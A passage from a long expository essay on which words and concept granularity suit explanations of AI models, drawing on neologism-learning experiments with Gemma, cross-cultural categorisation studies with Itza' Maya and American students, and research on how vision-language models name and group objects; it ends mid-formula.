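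One of the concepts shows how hard naming can be. In one puzzle, the grandmaster wanted to put a bishop on a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated to that same square. This weakness later let AlphaZero give up its queen for a long-term advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepared the sacrifice of a pawn near White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four.

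The players never saw a name for any concept, and examples seem to have been enough for them to learn. The study therefore supports the claim that people can learn from a machine's concepts, but not that they need new words to do it. A name might have helped the grandmasters discuss the idea with each other afterwards, which is the use Hewitt and colleagues have in mind.

### Teaching a new word to a language model

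Neologism learning does use new words, but the learner is a language model. Before a language model processes a token, it converts the token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The method works as follows:

1. Freeze the model so that none of its existing parameters can change.
2. Add one new word to its vocabulary, starting from the embedding of an unrelated word.
3. Write prompts that contain the new word, such as a question followed by "Give me a ferch answer". Pair each prompt with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
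4. Adjust only the new embedding, so that the first kind of response becomes more likely than the second.
5. Ask the model what the new word means.
6. Put the model's description into a fresh prompt in place of the word, and check whether it produces the same behaviour.

Because the rest of the model is frozen, it behaves exactly as before when the word is absent. The examples in step 3 determine how broad the word's meaning is, much as the user's choice of pictures determines how broad a concept activation vector is.

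The 2025 position paper introduced the first four steps with small demonstrations on Gemma, a family of open models from Google. In one, the model had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Ordinary Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so 100 guesses gave it only about a 20% chance of hitting a randomly chosen number. A new word trained to mean "diverse" made its guesses much more varied.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, added the last two steps and ran a larger test on Gemma-3-4B. They trained a word for each of seven concepts, using 2,100 examples per word, and tested it on 100 new questions. The score is the share of the gap between ordinary behaviour and the training examples that the word closed:

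(result − ordinary behaviour) / (training examples − ordinary behaviour)

For example, Gemma's ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences, and the single-sentence training examples averaged 1.2. The new word closed 98% of that gap. A score above 100% means the behaviour went further than in the examples.

| Concept | New word | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 36% | 39% | −1% |
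| Short answer | 105% | 110% | 36% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 23% |
| Wrong answer | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 25% |

The new words controlled the model well, except when used to request long answers. The long descriptions did nearly as well on average, but Gemma had help from a stronger model in writing them. Gemma answered 12 questions about each word, and Gemini-2.5-Flash turned the answers into a single instruction.

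A description can also score well without being accurate. The training examples for "wrong answer" came from a prompt that asked for factually wrong or otherwise incorrect answers. The description told the model to be confused or unhelpful, and often to reply with one random word or a string of characters. The description closed 127% of the gap because a random word is a wrong answer. But a person who read it would expect gibberish, and might not recognise a fluent, confident falsehood as the same concept.

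The single-word synonyms did much worse, and the starting embeddings may be one reason. The new word for frequent use of "like" started from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it included "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single" itself, which reflect the starting embedding more than the meaning the word was trained to have.

All seven concepts were human ones, and the researchers generated the training examples from existing plain English descriptions of them. The concept "likely" was closer to a machine concept. It meant a response to which Gemini assigned a higher probability than it did to a reference answer. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time when the prompt used the new word and 28% of the time when it contained five examples instead.

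### A word that means brevity only to models

In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for ten synonyms of a new word it had learned for single-sentence answers. Gemma falsely claimed that the word was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", then listed words such as "no", "absence" and "lack". When the researchers added "Give me a lack answer" to ordinary questions, the average length of Gemma's answers fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, it gave little more than a list of ingredients and the instruction to repeat. The phrase also shortened the answers of Gemini-2.5-Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

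The phrasing of the request doesn't seem to explain this, because asking Gemma for a "record" answer in the main experiment left the length unchanged. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that reliably produces a behaviour in models but seems unrelated to that behaviour to a person.

"Lack" is good evidence for the premise that old words mislead, since two models respond to this ordinary English word in a way no English speaker would guess. It also exposes a problem with the last step of the method, which puts a description back into a prompt to test whether the model responds to it. "Lack" partly passes that test, but if an audit tool gave "lack" as the meaning of a unit that shortens answers, the auditor would probably look for missing information. A description for overseers therefore has to pass a second test, in which a person reads it and predicts what the model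 will do.

The language-model experiments show that a new word can control a model, which is useful to someone who writes prompts, but they did not test whether people understood the word. The closest they came was a demonstration in the position paper, in which Hewitt and colleagues trained a word to mean "good" by Gemma's own standards, using the responses that Gemma had scored highest and lowest. Gemma wrote effusive prose when asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely good in this sense, and refused on safety grounds when asked for an extremely "not good" one. The researchers could see from these outputs that Gemma rates refusals poorly. A proper test would give some people the new word with examples, others a description and others the closest English word, then ask all of them to predict the model's responses to new prompts.

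### Three reasons not to bother

Larger models already handle human language and ideas far better than earlier ones did, so some people expect the problem to disappear as models grow. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will widen the gap between human and machine concepts again, since people can't yet do what such systems do. But superhuman performance doesn't necessarily widen that gap, because, as Schut and colleagues note, a machine can also beat people through computing power or by reasoning in new ways with familiar knowledge.

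Research on chess gives the reply some support. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a model that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers but only 50–65% in its deeper ones. However, they compared layers of one model, not small models with large ones. Human concepts may also be hard to detect in a layer even if no new concepts have replaced them. The reply is most convincing for systems that outperform experts and matters less for a loan model that mostly uses income and payment history.

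The second objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always combine them into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but they argue that long descriptions are a burden (imagine having no word for "house") and that short words combine easily into others, such as "houseboat". The value of a new word therefore depends on how often the reader will use it. An auditor who meets the same odd concept every day could save time by learning "ferch", but a loan applicant will read only one letter, and a coined word in it would be harder to dispute than a long sentence. The Gemma results also support the objection, since long descriptions did nearly as well as new words for most of the seven concepts.

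Others want a complete map of a model's circuits and what each one does, with as little abstraction as possible. Hewitt and colleagues reply that this would not scale to large models. They add that biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans* without coming to understand the worm. They also ask which level of detail is right, since layers, single units and even the chip's atoms are all candidates. These are good reasons to think a map alone won't help an overseer. But a coined word needs something definite to refer to, and a partial map could supply it, so the two projects are less opposed than Hewitt and colleagues suggest. The question of level also applies to new words, because someone has to choose the examples that fix what a word covers, just as someone has to choose an SAE's dictionary size.

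### Whether names help people learn

Psychologists have tested whether people learn a category more easily when they have words for its attributes. In *Finding categories through words*, Zettersten and Lupyan (2020) showed people circles made up of three colours and asked them to sort the circles into two groups. One of the colours always showed which group a circle belonged to. Half of the participants saw colours that people name consistently, such as blue and orange, and the other half saw colours that people name in many different ways, such as a murky yellow. The most common name for that yellow, "mustard", made up only 7% of responses.

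Over 24 trials, people sorted 84.0% of the circles correctly when the colours were easy to name and 67.7% when they were not. The easy-to-name deciding colours also differed more from each other, so the researchers repeated the experiment with red and brown, which are more alike than the two hard-to-name colours. The easy-to-name colours still had an advantage, though a smaller one (82.7% against 75.0%). Across the two experiments, 18 of the 100 participants failed to reach 75% accuracy by the end, and 16 of those 18 had the hard-to-name colours. Five further experiments, three of them with shapes, also found an advantage for attributes that are easy to name.

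Zettersten and Lupyan propose that a short name helps because it makes a rule easier to think of and test. "It is about redness" is a simpler guess than "it is about that pinkish-purplish colour". *Nameability Supports Rule-Based Category Learning* (2023) found a smaller advantage in children aged four to six than in adults. Children who knew more of the difficult colour words did better on categories made from those colours. This fits the idea that the words themselves help, though children with larger vocabularies may also learn faster in general.

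These findings favour familiar words when a volunteer is new to a term. When she first meets "ferch", it is no easier to use than a colour she can't name, and "small", "brown" and "thin support" would help her more. The case for a new word depends on how useful it is once she has learned it. Zettersten and Lupyan cite earlier experiments in which made-up names for categories that were hard to put into words substantially improved learning. It would be sensible to introduce a coined word through attributes that already have names, with examples of what it does and doesn't cover.

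This may not work for every machine concept, because the colour experiments had a simple rule to find. Rocks are harder to classify, since many of their features vary continuously and no single feature determines the type. According to *The Underappreciated Benefits of Interleaving for Category Learning*, a review that includes research on teaching rock classification, it is unclear whether describing the features helps. Descriptions can direct learners' attention to the features that matter, but may also lead them to neglect the rest. The AlphaZero concept with the bishop and the queen seems more like a type of rock than a rule about redness, so a name for it might not help much without the puzzles.

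## Whether people of different cultures share a level

Most designers prefer words that readers already share, because a new word has to be taught to every reader. But people from different communities may not share the same words. Suppose the wildlife survey recruits volunteers in Michigan and in a forest village in Guatemala. If people in Michigan say "bird" and the villagers say "vulture" or "woodpecker", a basic-level vocabulary chosen for one group will not suit the other. In the 1970s, anthropologists and psychologists looked for the level that people prefer and got different answers.

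### Oak or tree

The anthropologist Brent Berlin and his colleagues studied how people in small traditional communities name plants and animals. Berlin thought these names fall into a few ranks, which seem to recur in every society. In *Generic Species and Basic Levels*, Atran, Estin and colleagues (1997) used examples of such names from English and Itza', a Maya language of northern Guatemala.

| Rank | English | Itza' (translated) |
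|---|---|---|
| Kingdom | Animal | Animal |
| Life form | Bird | Bird (including bats) |
| Folk generic | Sparrow | Vulture |
| Folk specific | House sparrow | Black vulture |
| Varietal | Brown-backed house sparrow | Red-headed black vulture |

Berlin argued that people everywhere centre their knowledge of nature on the folk-generic rank, which is fairly narrow despite its name and contains kinds such as oak, trout and sparrow. People can recognise these kinds without close study and usually give them one-word names. Names at the next rank down tend to add a word, as in "white oak".

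This is why Rosch and colleagues had expected "sparrow", not "bird", to be a basic name for their Californian students. But "bird" had 14 attributes, and the names below it averaged only 16. "Tree" had 10 against 11 for the names below it, and "fish" had 8 against 9.7. In another experiment, students described the movements they make when using or interacting with a thing. Rosch and colleagues counted 17 shared movements for "fish" and an average of 13 for trout, bass and salmon, so "fish" was already basic for these students.

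Medin and Waxman, in *Conceptual organization*, offer three possible reasons for the conflict. The students may simply have known less about nature than the people Berlin studied. They may also have lived among fewer species, and in a place with one kind of fish and one kind of bird, "fish" and "bird" would be specific enough. Or the methods may have caused the conflict, since Berlin relied heavily on names and Rosch more on perception. Medin and Waxman wanted researchers to give both kinds of community the same task.

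### One rank for naming and another for guessing

Coley, Medin and Atran (1997), in *Does rank have its privilege?*, did this with a task that neither Berlin nor Rosch had used. They asked 15 Itza' Maya, aged 54 to 80, and 30 American undergraduates how far a new fact about one kind of plant or animal would extend, for instance from white oaks to all oaks, or from oaks to all trees.

The Itza' participants knew the forest well, because the men farmed and hunted there and the women ran households without electricity or running water. The students, from Northwestern University near Chicago, knew very little about nature. Yet both groups trusted "oak" and not "tree", and their confidence dropped just above the folk-generic rank. If people reasoned best at the level where they name things, the Itza' would still have trusted "oak", but the students would have trusted "tree".

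Atran, Estin and colleagues found the same thing with 12 Itza' and 21 young people raised in Michigan. Each person answered more than 50 questions about whether all, some or none of a broader group would share a property of a narrower one. The questions covered every combination of ranks, such as "house sparrow" to "sparrow" or "house sparrow" straight to "animal". The researchers calculated how much of the variation in the answers depended on which side of each boundary the broader group fell on.

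| Boundary | Itza' | Michigan |
|---|---|---|
| Between "animal" and "bird" | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Between "bird" and "sparrow" | 37.2% | 19.5% |
| Between "sparrow" and "house sparrow" | 1.4% | 0.2% |

The boundary between "bird" and "sparrow" mattered most in both groups. The Michigan group also made a smaller distinction between "bird" and "animal", perhaps because they habitually name things at the level of "bird". The Itza' hardly made this second distinction.

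The samples are small, and the questions weren't identical. The Itza' heard only about diseases, while the Americans also heard about proteins and enzymes. But these differences would more easily explain disagreement than the agreement the researchers found.

Students who knew almost nothing about oaks still expected oaks to have a lot in common. Coley and colleagues explain this by noting that listing attributes tests what people know, whereas a question about an unfamiliar enzyme tests what they expect. The expectation may come from language. "Red oak" sounds like a kind of oak, but "oak" doesn't sound like a kind of anything, so a student could guess from the words alone that oaks belong together.

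This can't be the whole explanation if the hint comes only from the wording of the questions. The 1997 paper includes an experiment with 30 people that removed the advantage of these compound names, and Medin and Waxman report that the folk-generic rank came out ahead in every student study. Atran, Estin and colleagues suggest that people everywhere assume each kind of living thing has a hidden inner nature that makes it what it is. If so, the preference would apply only to plants and animals, and designers shouldn't expect it for concepts such as loans or lies.

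For students like these, the best word for naming a picture may be too broad for predicting what a model will do, but a narrower word can mislead them too. If a volunteer in Michigan learned that the survey model often misses house sparrows, she might expect it to miss other sparrows as well, but not birds in general. That inference suits a property like an enzyme, which sparrows plausibly share because they are related, but a model's mistakes need not follow biological relatedness. If the fence in the picture causes the mistake, the model will miss a pigeon on a fence and find a sparrow on a lawn. Volunteers in both countries can therefore make the same guess and be wrong.

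### Wolves, deer and a disease on an island

The two populations reasoned differently when they had to weigh two pieces of evidence. In a 1997 study by López and others, which Coley and colleagues describe, Itza' Maya people and students at the University of Michigan first sorted cards naming their local mammals into groups. The researchers used each population's groupings to measure how different its members considered any two mammals.

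Each person then answered four questions like the Chicago experts' question about tree diseases, but set on an imaginary island. In one, wolves and deer had one disease, wolves and coyotes had another, and the person had to choose which disease all the other mammals had. The students chose the disease of the more varied pair, here wolves and deer, 96% of the time. The Itza' did so 35% of the time on questions built in the same way from their own groups, reliably less often than chance.

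The Itza' could reason from varied samples when it suited the problem. Asked how to check several bags of corn by looking at only two cobs, they preferred one cob from each of two bags to two from the same bag. They also answered much as the students did when a question depended only on how similar two animals were. With the island diseases, however, they thought about how animals live. One woman, choosing between a disease of rats and mice and a disease of tapirs and squirrels, expected the rats' disease to spread further. She thought rats and mice lived close enough together to pass it on themselves, while tapirs and squirrels probably needed something like a biting bat to give them the same disease.

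The card sorting showed the same interest in how animals live. Many Itza' grouped monkeys with other climbing mammals and left the otter by itself because it lives in water. The students sorted mostly by size. "Animals that live in trees" isn't a broader or narrower version of "monkey", so moving up or down a taxonomy would never produce it.

Culture may not explain this difference, since the Chicago park workers described earlier reasoned about trees much as the Itza' reasoned about mammals. Medin and Atran point out in *The Native Mind* that the Itza' and the students also differed in age, schooling, literacy, language and livelihood. The Itza' sample consisted of elders who spoke a dying language, whereas a typical Itza' person now speaks mainly Spanish. Researchers can't control for all of these differences. Removing the effect of farming and hunting in the forest, for instance, might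 remove part of Itza' culture. Comparing the Itza' with American tree experts as well as students partly solves the problem, because it shows that being American doesn't determine how a person reasons.

These habits could lead two auditors to make different predictions from the same explanation. Suppose a report lists two errors by the survey model, one on a sparrow and one on a heron. An auditor who reasons like the students might expect errors on all sorts of birds, because sparrows and herons are so different. One who reasons like the Itza' might look for what the pictures have in common, notice that both birds were standing by water, and expect errors only there. Both predictions would need checking against more pictures, but changing "sparrow" to "bird" in the report wouldn't make them more alike.

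### Forgetting the names of trees

Familiarity with nature seems to explain a good part of the difference in naming. Atran, Medin and Ross (2004), in *Evolution and Devolution of Knowledge*, interviewed an honours student at a major American university who could name oak, pine, spruce and cherry trees before resorting to "evergreen" and "Christmas tree". She said she knew a lot about angiosperms and gymnosperms, but this was biology and "not really about plants and trees". Northwestern students tended to identify trees and birds only as "tree" and "bird", while the Itza' overwhelmingly used narrower names.

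The change shows up in written English too. Atran, Medin and Ross describe a 1999 study of the dated quotations that the *Oxford English Dictionary* uses to illustrate its entries. The researchers counted mentions of trees in quotations meant to illustrate other words. In the twentieth century, use of "tree" fell by 26% and use of names such as "oak" fell by 50%. Words for broad groups of manufactured things, such as "furniture" and "clothes", became more common.

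What people write about is only an indirect measure of what they can recognise, and the dictionary's choice of books and journals may have changed over time. But a general loss of interest in nature, or a shift towards books about city life, would not alone explain why "oak" declined so much faster than "tree".

Familiarity can also vary within one culture. Among the Tzotzil Maya of Chiapas, Mexico, tree species are much more prominent in women's minds than in men's. Atran, Medin and Ross think this is because recent changes have drawn men away from nature. These women and men largely share a language and a way of life, so "culture" is too broad a word for this difference.

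Atran, Medin and Ross therefore argue that students are unusual compared with most communities that anthropologists have studied, because they have lost the ability to recognise kinds that people elsewhere learn as children. Psychologists say that a birdwatcher has acquired an unusually narrow basic level because they compare her with students. The students still expect oaks to share hidden properties, which would explain why their guesses resemble those of the Itza'.

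A bird-sorting experiment supports this low opinion of the students. Itza' participants, American birdwatchers and American students each sorted pictures of 104 birds from the Chicago area and 104 from Guatemala. The table shows how closely the bird groups they made matched scientific classification, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Who sorted | Chicago birds | Guatemalan birds |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.4 | 0.3 |
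| Itza' | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Birdwatchers | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The Itza' did slightly better than the students even on the American birds, which they did not know. People who know one forest well may learn what to look for in any bird.

This research is encouraging for keeping a single record and showing it to different readers at different levels. Across several cultures, the way people grouped plants and animals correlated with scientific classification at an average of 0.75 at the folk-generic rank, so readers would probably mostly agree on which birds in the record are sparrows.

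With the broader ranks included, however, the correlation fell to about 0.5. The Itza' word for "bird" also covers bats, so a translated explanation that the survey model "keeps every bird" would lead an Itza' volunteer to expect pictures of bats. The narrower word "vulture" would cause less trouble here, though a designer might think the broad word simplest and safest to translate. Itza' participants also drew only particular kinds of bird, whereas the students could easily draw a bird of no particular kind, so the broad word may bring less to mind for people who rarely think at that level.

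### Shared words with different meanings

A translator could easily find the bat problem by asking what the Itza' word covers, but speakers of the same language may have different concepts without realising it. In 2023, Martí and colleagues reported in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* that people's judgements of similarity among familiar animals, and among politicians, fall into many distinct patterns. They estimated that the concept behind even a common noun has at least 10 to 30 measurably different versions in one population. People also greatly overestimated how many others shared their version.

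People can agree about what a word refers to and still judge similarity differently. Two volunteers might pick out the same penguins but disagree about whether a penguin is more like a seal or a chicken. This disagreement does no harm if they only check a label against a picture. It matters more when they use the label to predict what the model will do with other pictures, because people tend to extend a fact to whatever seems similar. They are also unlikely to ask what the designer meant, since they think others share their concept.

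*Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment* (Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan, 2020) compared words for 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. It used large collections of text to find each word's semantic neighbours, the words with the most similar patterns of use. The words for "bird" in two languages are well aligned if their neighbours translate into one another. Words for numbers, quantities and family relations aligned best, while words for natural kinds, common actions and manufactured things aligned much less well. Languages aligned better if they were historically related, or if their speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures.

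This counts against the idea that concrete everyday words are the safest choice for an international audience, since "bird" and "chair" belong to the groups that aligned less well. Still, a word's neighbours reflect what people write about as well as what the word refers to. If sparrows appear mainly in recipes in one language and in love songs in another, the two words will have different neighbours but name the same bird. Neither this study nor the one by Martí and colleagues tested which level people prefer, but both give designers reason to doubt that choosing the right level and translating the word correctly will give every reader the same concept.

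### Who takes part in explanation studies

Most research on AI explanations has not examined cultural differences. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 studies, published between January 2012 and July 2022, in which people responded to explanations of AI decisions. In 93.7% of them, the researchers showed no awareness that culture might affect the results. Almost half (99) didn't report which country or region the participants came from.

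Of the 107 studies that did, 87 had tested only people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries, which contain about 12% of the world's population. Another 11 had mixed samples, and 9 had tested only people from other countries. The United States appeared in 53 of the studies, and the next most common country, the United Kingdom, in 13. In 75 of the 107 studies, researchers drew conclusions about "users", "people" or "humans" in general, though 63 of those 75 had purely Western samples. Of the 34 reviews of the field that Peters and Carman examined, 28 didn't mention that people's needs might vary between cultures.

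Peters and Carman mainly discuss what kind of cause an explanation cites, which is a separate choice from granularity. Psychologists have found that people in countries such as the United States tend to explain behaviour by what is going on inside a person, while people in countries such as India, Korea and China more often refer to roles, rules and circumstances. Most AI explanations resemble the first kind. An exercise app might tell a learner that it "thinks" an exercise matches her level. Peters and Carman suggest an alternative that mentions how well the exercise suited most other users at that level. Both versions could use equally broad or narrow concepts. None of the 206 studies had compared how people from different cultures respond to the two kinds, so the suggestion that some readers would prefer the second is a reasonable guess based on research into how people explain each other's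 behaviour.

Peters and Carman also list some findings more closely related to level. In earlier experiments, East Asian participants preferred more detailed explanations than Western participants did, and were more likely to group objects by similarity. More detail could mean narrower concepts, but it could also mean more concepts, or more about the context. A designer who responded by changing "bird" to "house sparrow" might not be adding the kind of detail people wanted. Peters and Carman also warn against dividing the world into two kinds of culture, since people within a country differ a great deal.

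The samples in their review are now more than four years old, but the limitation persists. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports an experiment on parole decisions with non-experts in the United States. The researchers balanced the sample by race and sex, and acknowledge that people in other geopolitical contexts may respond differently to the visual explanations.

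The Worldwide Universities Network (WUN, 2026) describes a broader test, a planned online experiment in Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America. Universities in Indonesia, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada will oversee the data collection. One group will do short, high-stakes tasks with a version of ChatGPT that has added explanation features. The results could show whether these features help people equally in different regions. However, recruiting mostly through an online platform will probably leave out people like the Itza' elders, who reasoned so differently from the students about the island diseases.

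### How to separate culture from familiarity

To find out whether communities need different levels of explanation, researchers would have to vary both the level and the community in the same experiment. Suppose a model keeps only pictures of one kind of bird, such as vultures or sparrows. Some people in each community would read that it responds to "a certain kind of bird", and others would read the name of the kind in their own language. Everyone would then predict which new pictures the model will keep. The narrow name should help in both communities, since it describes the model better, but a much larger benefit in one would suggest that they need different levels. An overall difference in scores between the communities would not be evidence of this, because one group might just be more used to tests.

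The two sets of bird pictures, from Chicago and Guatemala, would let researchers separate familiarity from other influences. If Itza' volunteers gained more from narrow names only when the birds were Guatemalan, familiarity would be the likely reason, and a designer could teach people the local birds or check which ones they know. If they gained more with both sets, the reason would involve something more general about how they think of birds, and giving the Michigan volunteers a few lessons in bird identification might not close the gap. Including American birdwatchers would also help, since they know the birds but don't share the Itza' way of life.

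Country would be a poor stand-in for culture in such an experiment. Peters and Carman recommend recording people's nationality, country of residence, ethnic background and home language separately, along with relevant attitudes, and checking which of these best predicts their responses. A short naming test would also be useful, because a person who calls every pictured bird "bird" may need the same explanation whether she lives in Chicago or in a Guatemalan town.

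Researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with the concepts that most overseers use. The evidence for a shared rank comes from plants and animals, which have bodies, ancestors and a classification that people in very different places can largely work out by looking. "Unstable income" has none of these, so a salaried clerk might call an income unstable if it includes any month without pay, while a farmer who earns nearly everything at harvest might consider such months normal.

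## Whether machine-chosen concepts fall where human ones do

A machine often chooses the vocabulary of an explanation, and its concept of "unstable income" could cover different cases than either the clerk or the farmer would expect. Researchers have looked for such differences in the names models give to things, in how models group things internally, and in the units that SAEs find. A model can agree with people on names without grouping things as they do. For example, a survey model could label every sparrow a "bird" and still represent a flying sparrow as more like a kite than like a duck. A volunteer would then read a familiar word and expect the wrong pictures.

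### What models call things

Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025), in *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, tested whether models that answer in text about pictures tend to use basic-level names, as people do. They gave two small open models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo, 28,250 photographs from the Ecoset collection, 50 for each of 565 everyday categories such as "airplane" and "antelope". The prompt asked for a description of the main subject "in minimal words", and a program checked whether the answer contained the category's name. In a second run, the model first had to say what an expert on the object is called and claim to be one. The table shows how many answers contained the basic name.

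| Prompt | Llama | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 17,030 (60%) | 14,766 (52%) |
| Acting as an expert | 15,380 (54%) | 13,901 (49%) |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level, because the basic name appeared in more than half of the ordinary answers. They chose this threshold because the basic name is supposed to be the one people use most. But a name can be the most common of three with only a little over a third of the answers, and the students in the 1976 naming experiment used basic names almost 99% of the time. A rate of 52% is therefore well above the minimum for the most common name but far below the students' rate.

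Word matching adds to the difficulty because it counts "kitchen chair", a subordinate name, as basic when it finds "chair" in it. It also doesn't show whether an answer without the expected word is broader, narrower, a synonym or wrong. Asking for as few words as possible may also favour basic names, which tend to be short.

The drop in the expert run resembles the shift towards narrower names in human experts, and Sawyer and colleagues interpret it that way, but their count can't show whether the other answers became narrower or broader. Both runs also had a limit of 30 tokens, and the expert answers used some of those tokens to state the role. One began "Marinier. I am a Marinier" before mentioning the anchor in the picture, so some answers may have reached the limit before they named anything. Sorting a few hundred answers by hand would show how often this happened.

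The reported statistics don't follow from the counts either. The test divides the difference between two proportions by its standard error. For Llama, the difference is 0.058 and the standard error is 0.0042, which gives about 14, but the paper reports 77. For Molmo, the counts give about 7, but the paper reports 17. Both drops are still significant, though the corrected figures probably overstate the certainty too, because the test treats the answers as independent, but a model that calls one aeroplane a "jet" will probably do the same with others among the 50.

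The paper also reports that both models used basic names more often for living things than for other objects. This holds for the ordinary prompt. In the expert role, the counts show that Molmo used basic names slightly less often for living things (48.9%) than for other objects (49.4%), though the difference is too small to distinguish from chance.

To judge whether 60% is human-like, researchers would need people's descriptions of the same photographs. *Cross-Lingual and Cross-Cultural Variation in Image Descriptions* (2024) analyzes human descriptions of other images in several languages. It measures how specific the descriptions are by the depth of their words in WordNet, a taxonomy of words. In every language, most of the things people mentioned were at depths 5 to 10, and fewer were very general or very specific. This fits the idea of a basic level only loosely, because a range of six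 depths could include "furniture", "chair" and "armchair".

Colour is one case where models divide things more finely than people do. *Color Names in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that the models it tested used 21 common colour terms, whereas studies of people find 11 basic ones. Some models used only the core terms, while others added words for lightness. The two totals aren't quite comparable, since people also use terms like "light blue". The choice of language model also affected colour naming, independently of how well the system processed images. How finely a system names things may therefore depend more on its language component than on what it can distinguish in a picture.

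### Kinds of fir and orchid

Sharing a taxonomy also means agreeing on what belongs under each basic name. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) asked 365 Italian speakers to list types of things such as dogs, firs and pasta, covering 187 basic-level words in all. They gave the same task to eight models, two of which could also process images. They ranked the answers by how readily people or models produced them and compared the top five.

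The best model shared 24% of its top five with people, and the worst shared 10%. For dogs, people's top five were labrador, German shepherd, dachshund, chihuahua and golden retriever. The best model had three of these, plus beagle and Siberian husky, which also seem like breeds a person might name. The overall percentages are hard to judge without knowing how well a second group of Italians would match the first.

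The models' invented answers are a clearer problem. On average, about a third of their answers never appeared in a large collection of Italian text. Some followed the pattern of a real name, such as "white Scotch fir" or a 13-armed candelabrum, modelled on the five-armed one. But the largest model also listed 26 real kinds of orchid, while people listed 5. If a bottleneck model gets its concept list from a language model, the list could therefore include, at the subordinate level, kinds that don't exist and real kinds that the overseer has never heard of.

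Pedrotti and colleagues also gave each model up to ten of the kinds people had listed and tested which category name best completed a sentence saying what they were types of, meaning the name that was least surprising under the model's probabilities. Models picked the right basic name out of 187 between 84% and 98% of the time, but the right superordinate name out of only 12 between 38% and 64% of the time. This gap may overstate any preference for the basic level, because a model can often pick the right basic name by repeating a word it has just read. For example, "abete di Natale" (Christmas fir) already contains the word "abete" (fir).

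### Details without a name

A model's words can also leave out distinctions it makes internally. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed vision-language models two photographs of the same kind of object, marked a point on the first and asked which of four points on the second matched it. Some points had an everyday name, such as a bicycle's pedal, while others had none, such as the junction between the handlebars and the stem. In a simpler version, the models had to match either familiar shapes, such as stars, or made-up squiggles.

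The researchers also checked, without using the model's answer, which of the four options had activations most similar to those at the marked point. The table gives the results for one model, Qwen3VL-8B. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

| What the model had to match | Model's answer (better of two prompts) | Most similar activations |
|---|---|---|
| Points with a name | 65.3% | 68.6% |
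| Points without a name | 47.9% | 61.6% |
| Familiar shapes | 99.9% | 100% |
| Made-up shapes | 57.1% | 86.1% |

The answers were nearly as good as the activations allowed when the target had a name, but they missed much of the available information when it didn't. This gap between activations and answers was larger for unnamed things in nearly all the comparisons, although one small model showed the opposite on the photographs. The activation scores are slightly inflated in every row because they come from whichever layer did best. Asking Qwen3VL-8B to reason step by step reduced its accuracy at matching squiggles from 57.1% to 37.7%. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that it invented descriptions of the shapes and then relied on them.

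Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles closed much of the gap, which gives some support to coining words, at least when the learner is a model. Training directly on the matching task worked even better, and the models' activations then showed less sign of names, so models can evidently learn to use visual detail without putting it into words.

If an overseer asked such a model to explain itself, the explanation would probably mention the pedal and not the junction, even if the junction mattered more. It would use human-level concepts because those are the ones we have words for, and the overseer could easily conclude that the model represents a bicycle the way she does.

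### How language models group words

Comparing the internal vectors directly avoids this problem. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds, from psychology studies published between 1973 and 1978. They collected the vectors for these words from more than 40 language models, then grouped them using k-means, an algorithm designed to keep each vector close to the centre of its cluster.

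Adjusted mutual information measures how closely the clusters match the human categories, with 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match. All the models scored above chance. The typical score was about 0.45 at the input layer and 0.55 at a model's best layer. BERT-large, an early and fairly small model, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size.

This is good evidence that models group chairs with tables and robins with crows. It provides little evidence about which level of granularity the models would use on their own, because the researchers set the number of clusters to match the number of human categories.

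Agreement was weaker within categories. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues tested whether the vector for "robin" was closer than the vector for "penguin" to the vector for "bird". The correlation between closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. The layers that separated the categories best tended to match the typicality ratings less closely.

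Typicality can also be tested without measuring the distance between two vectors. Pedrotti and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which ChatGPT, when asked directly, gave typicality ratings comparable to those of human participants, with figures of 0.60 to 0.64. In their own test, models had to distinguish the kind that people named most readily from the kind they named least readily. The strongest model was right 61% to 73% of the time, depending on how many kinds people had listed, compared with 50% for guessing. A model may well be able to report which birds are typical without storing that knowledge as distance from the word "bird".

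### Measuring the compromise between brevity and detail

Shani and colleagues also wanted to know whether models and people strike the same balance between having few categories and keeping detail. Their measure adapts the information bottleneck, a method that compresses data while preserving whatever helps to predict something else. They had nothing else to predict, so they measured how similar the members of each category are:

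L = I(X;C) + β × D

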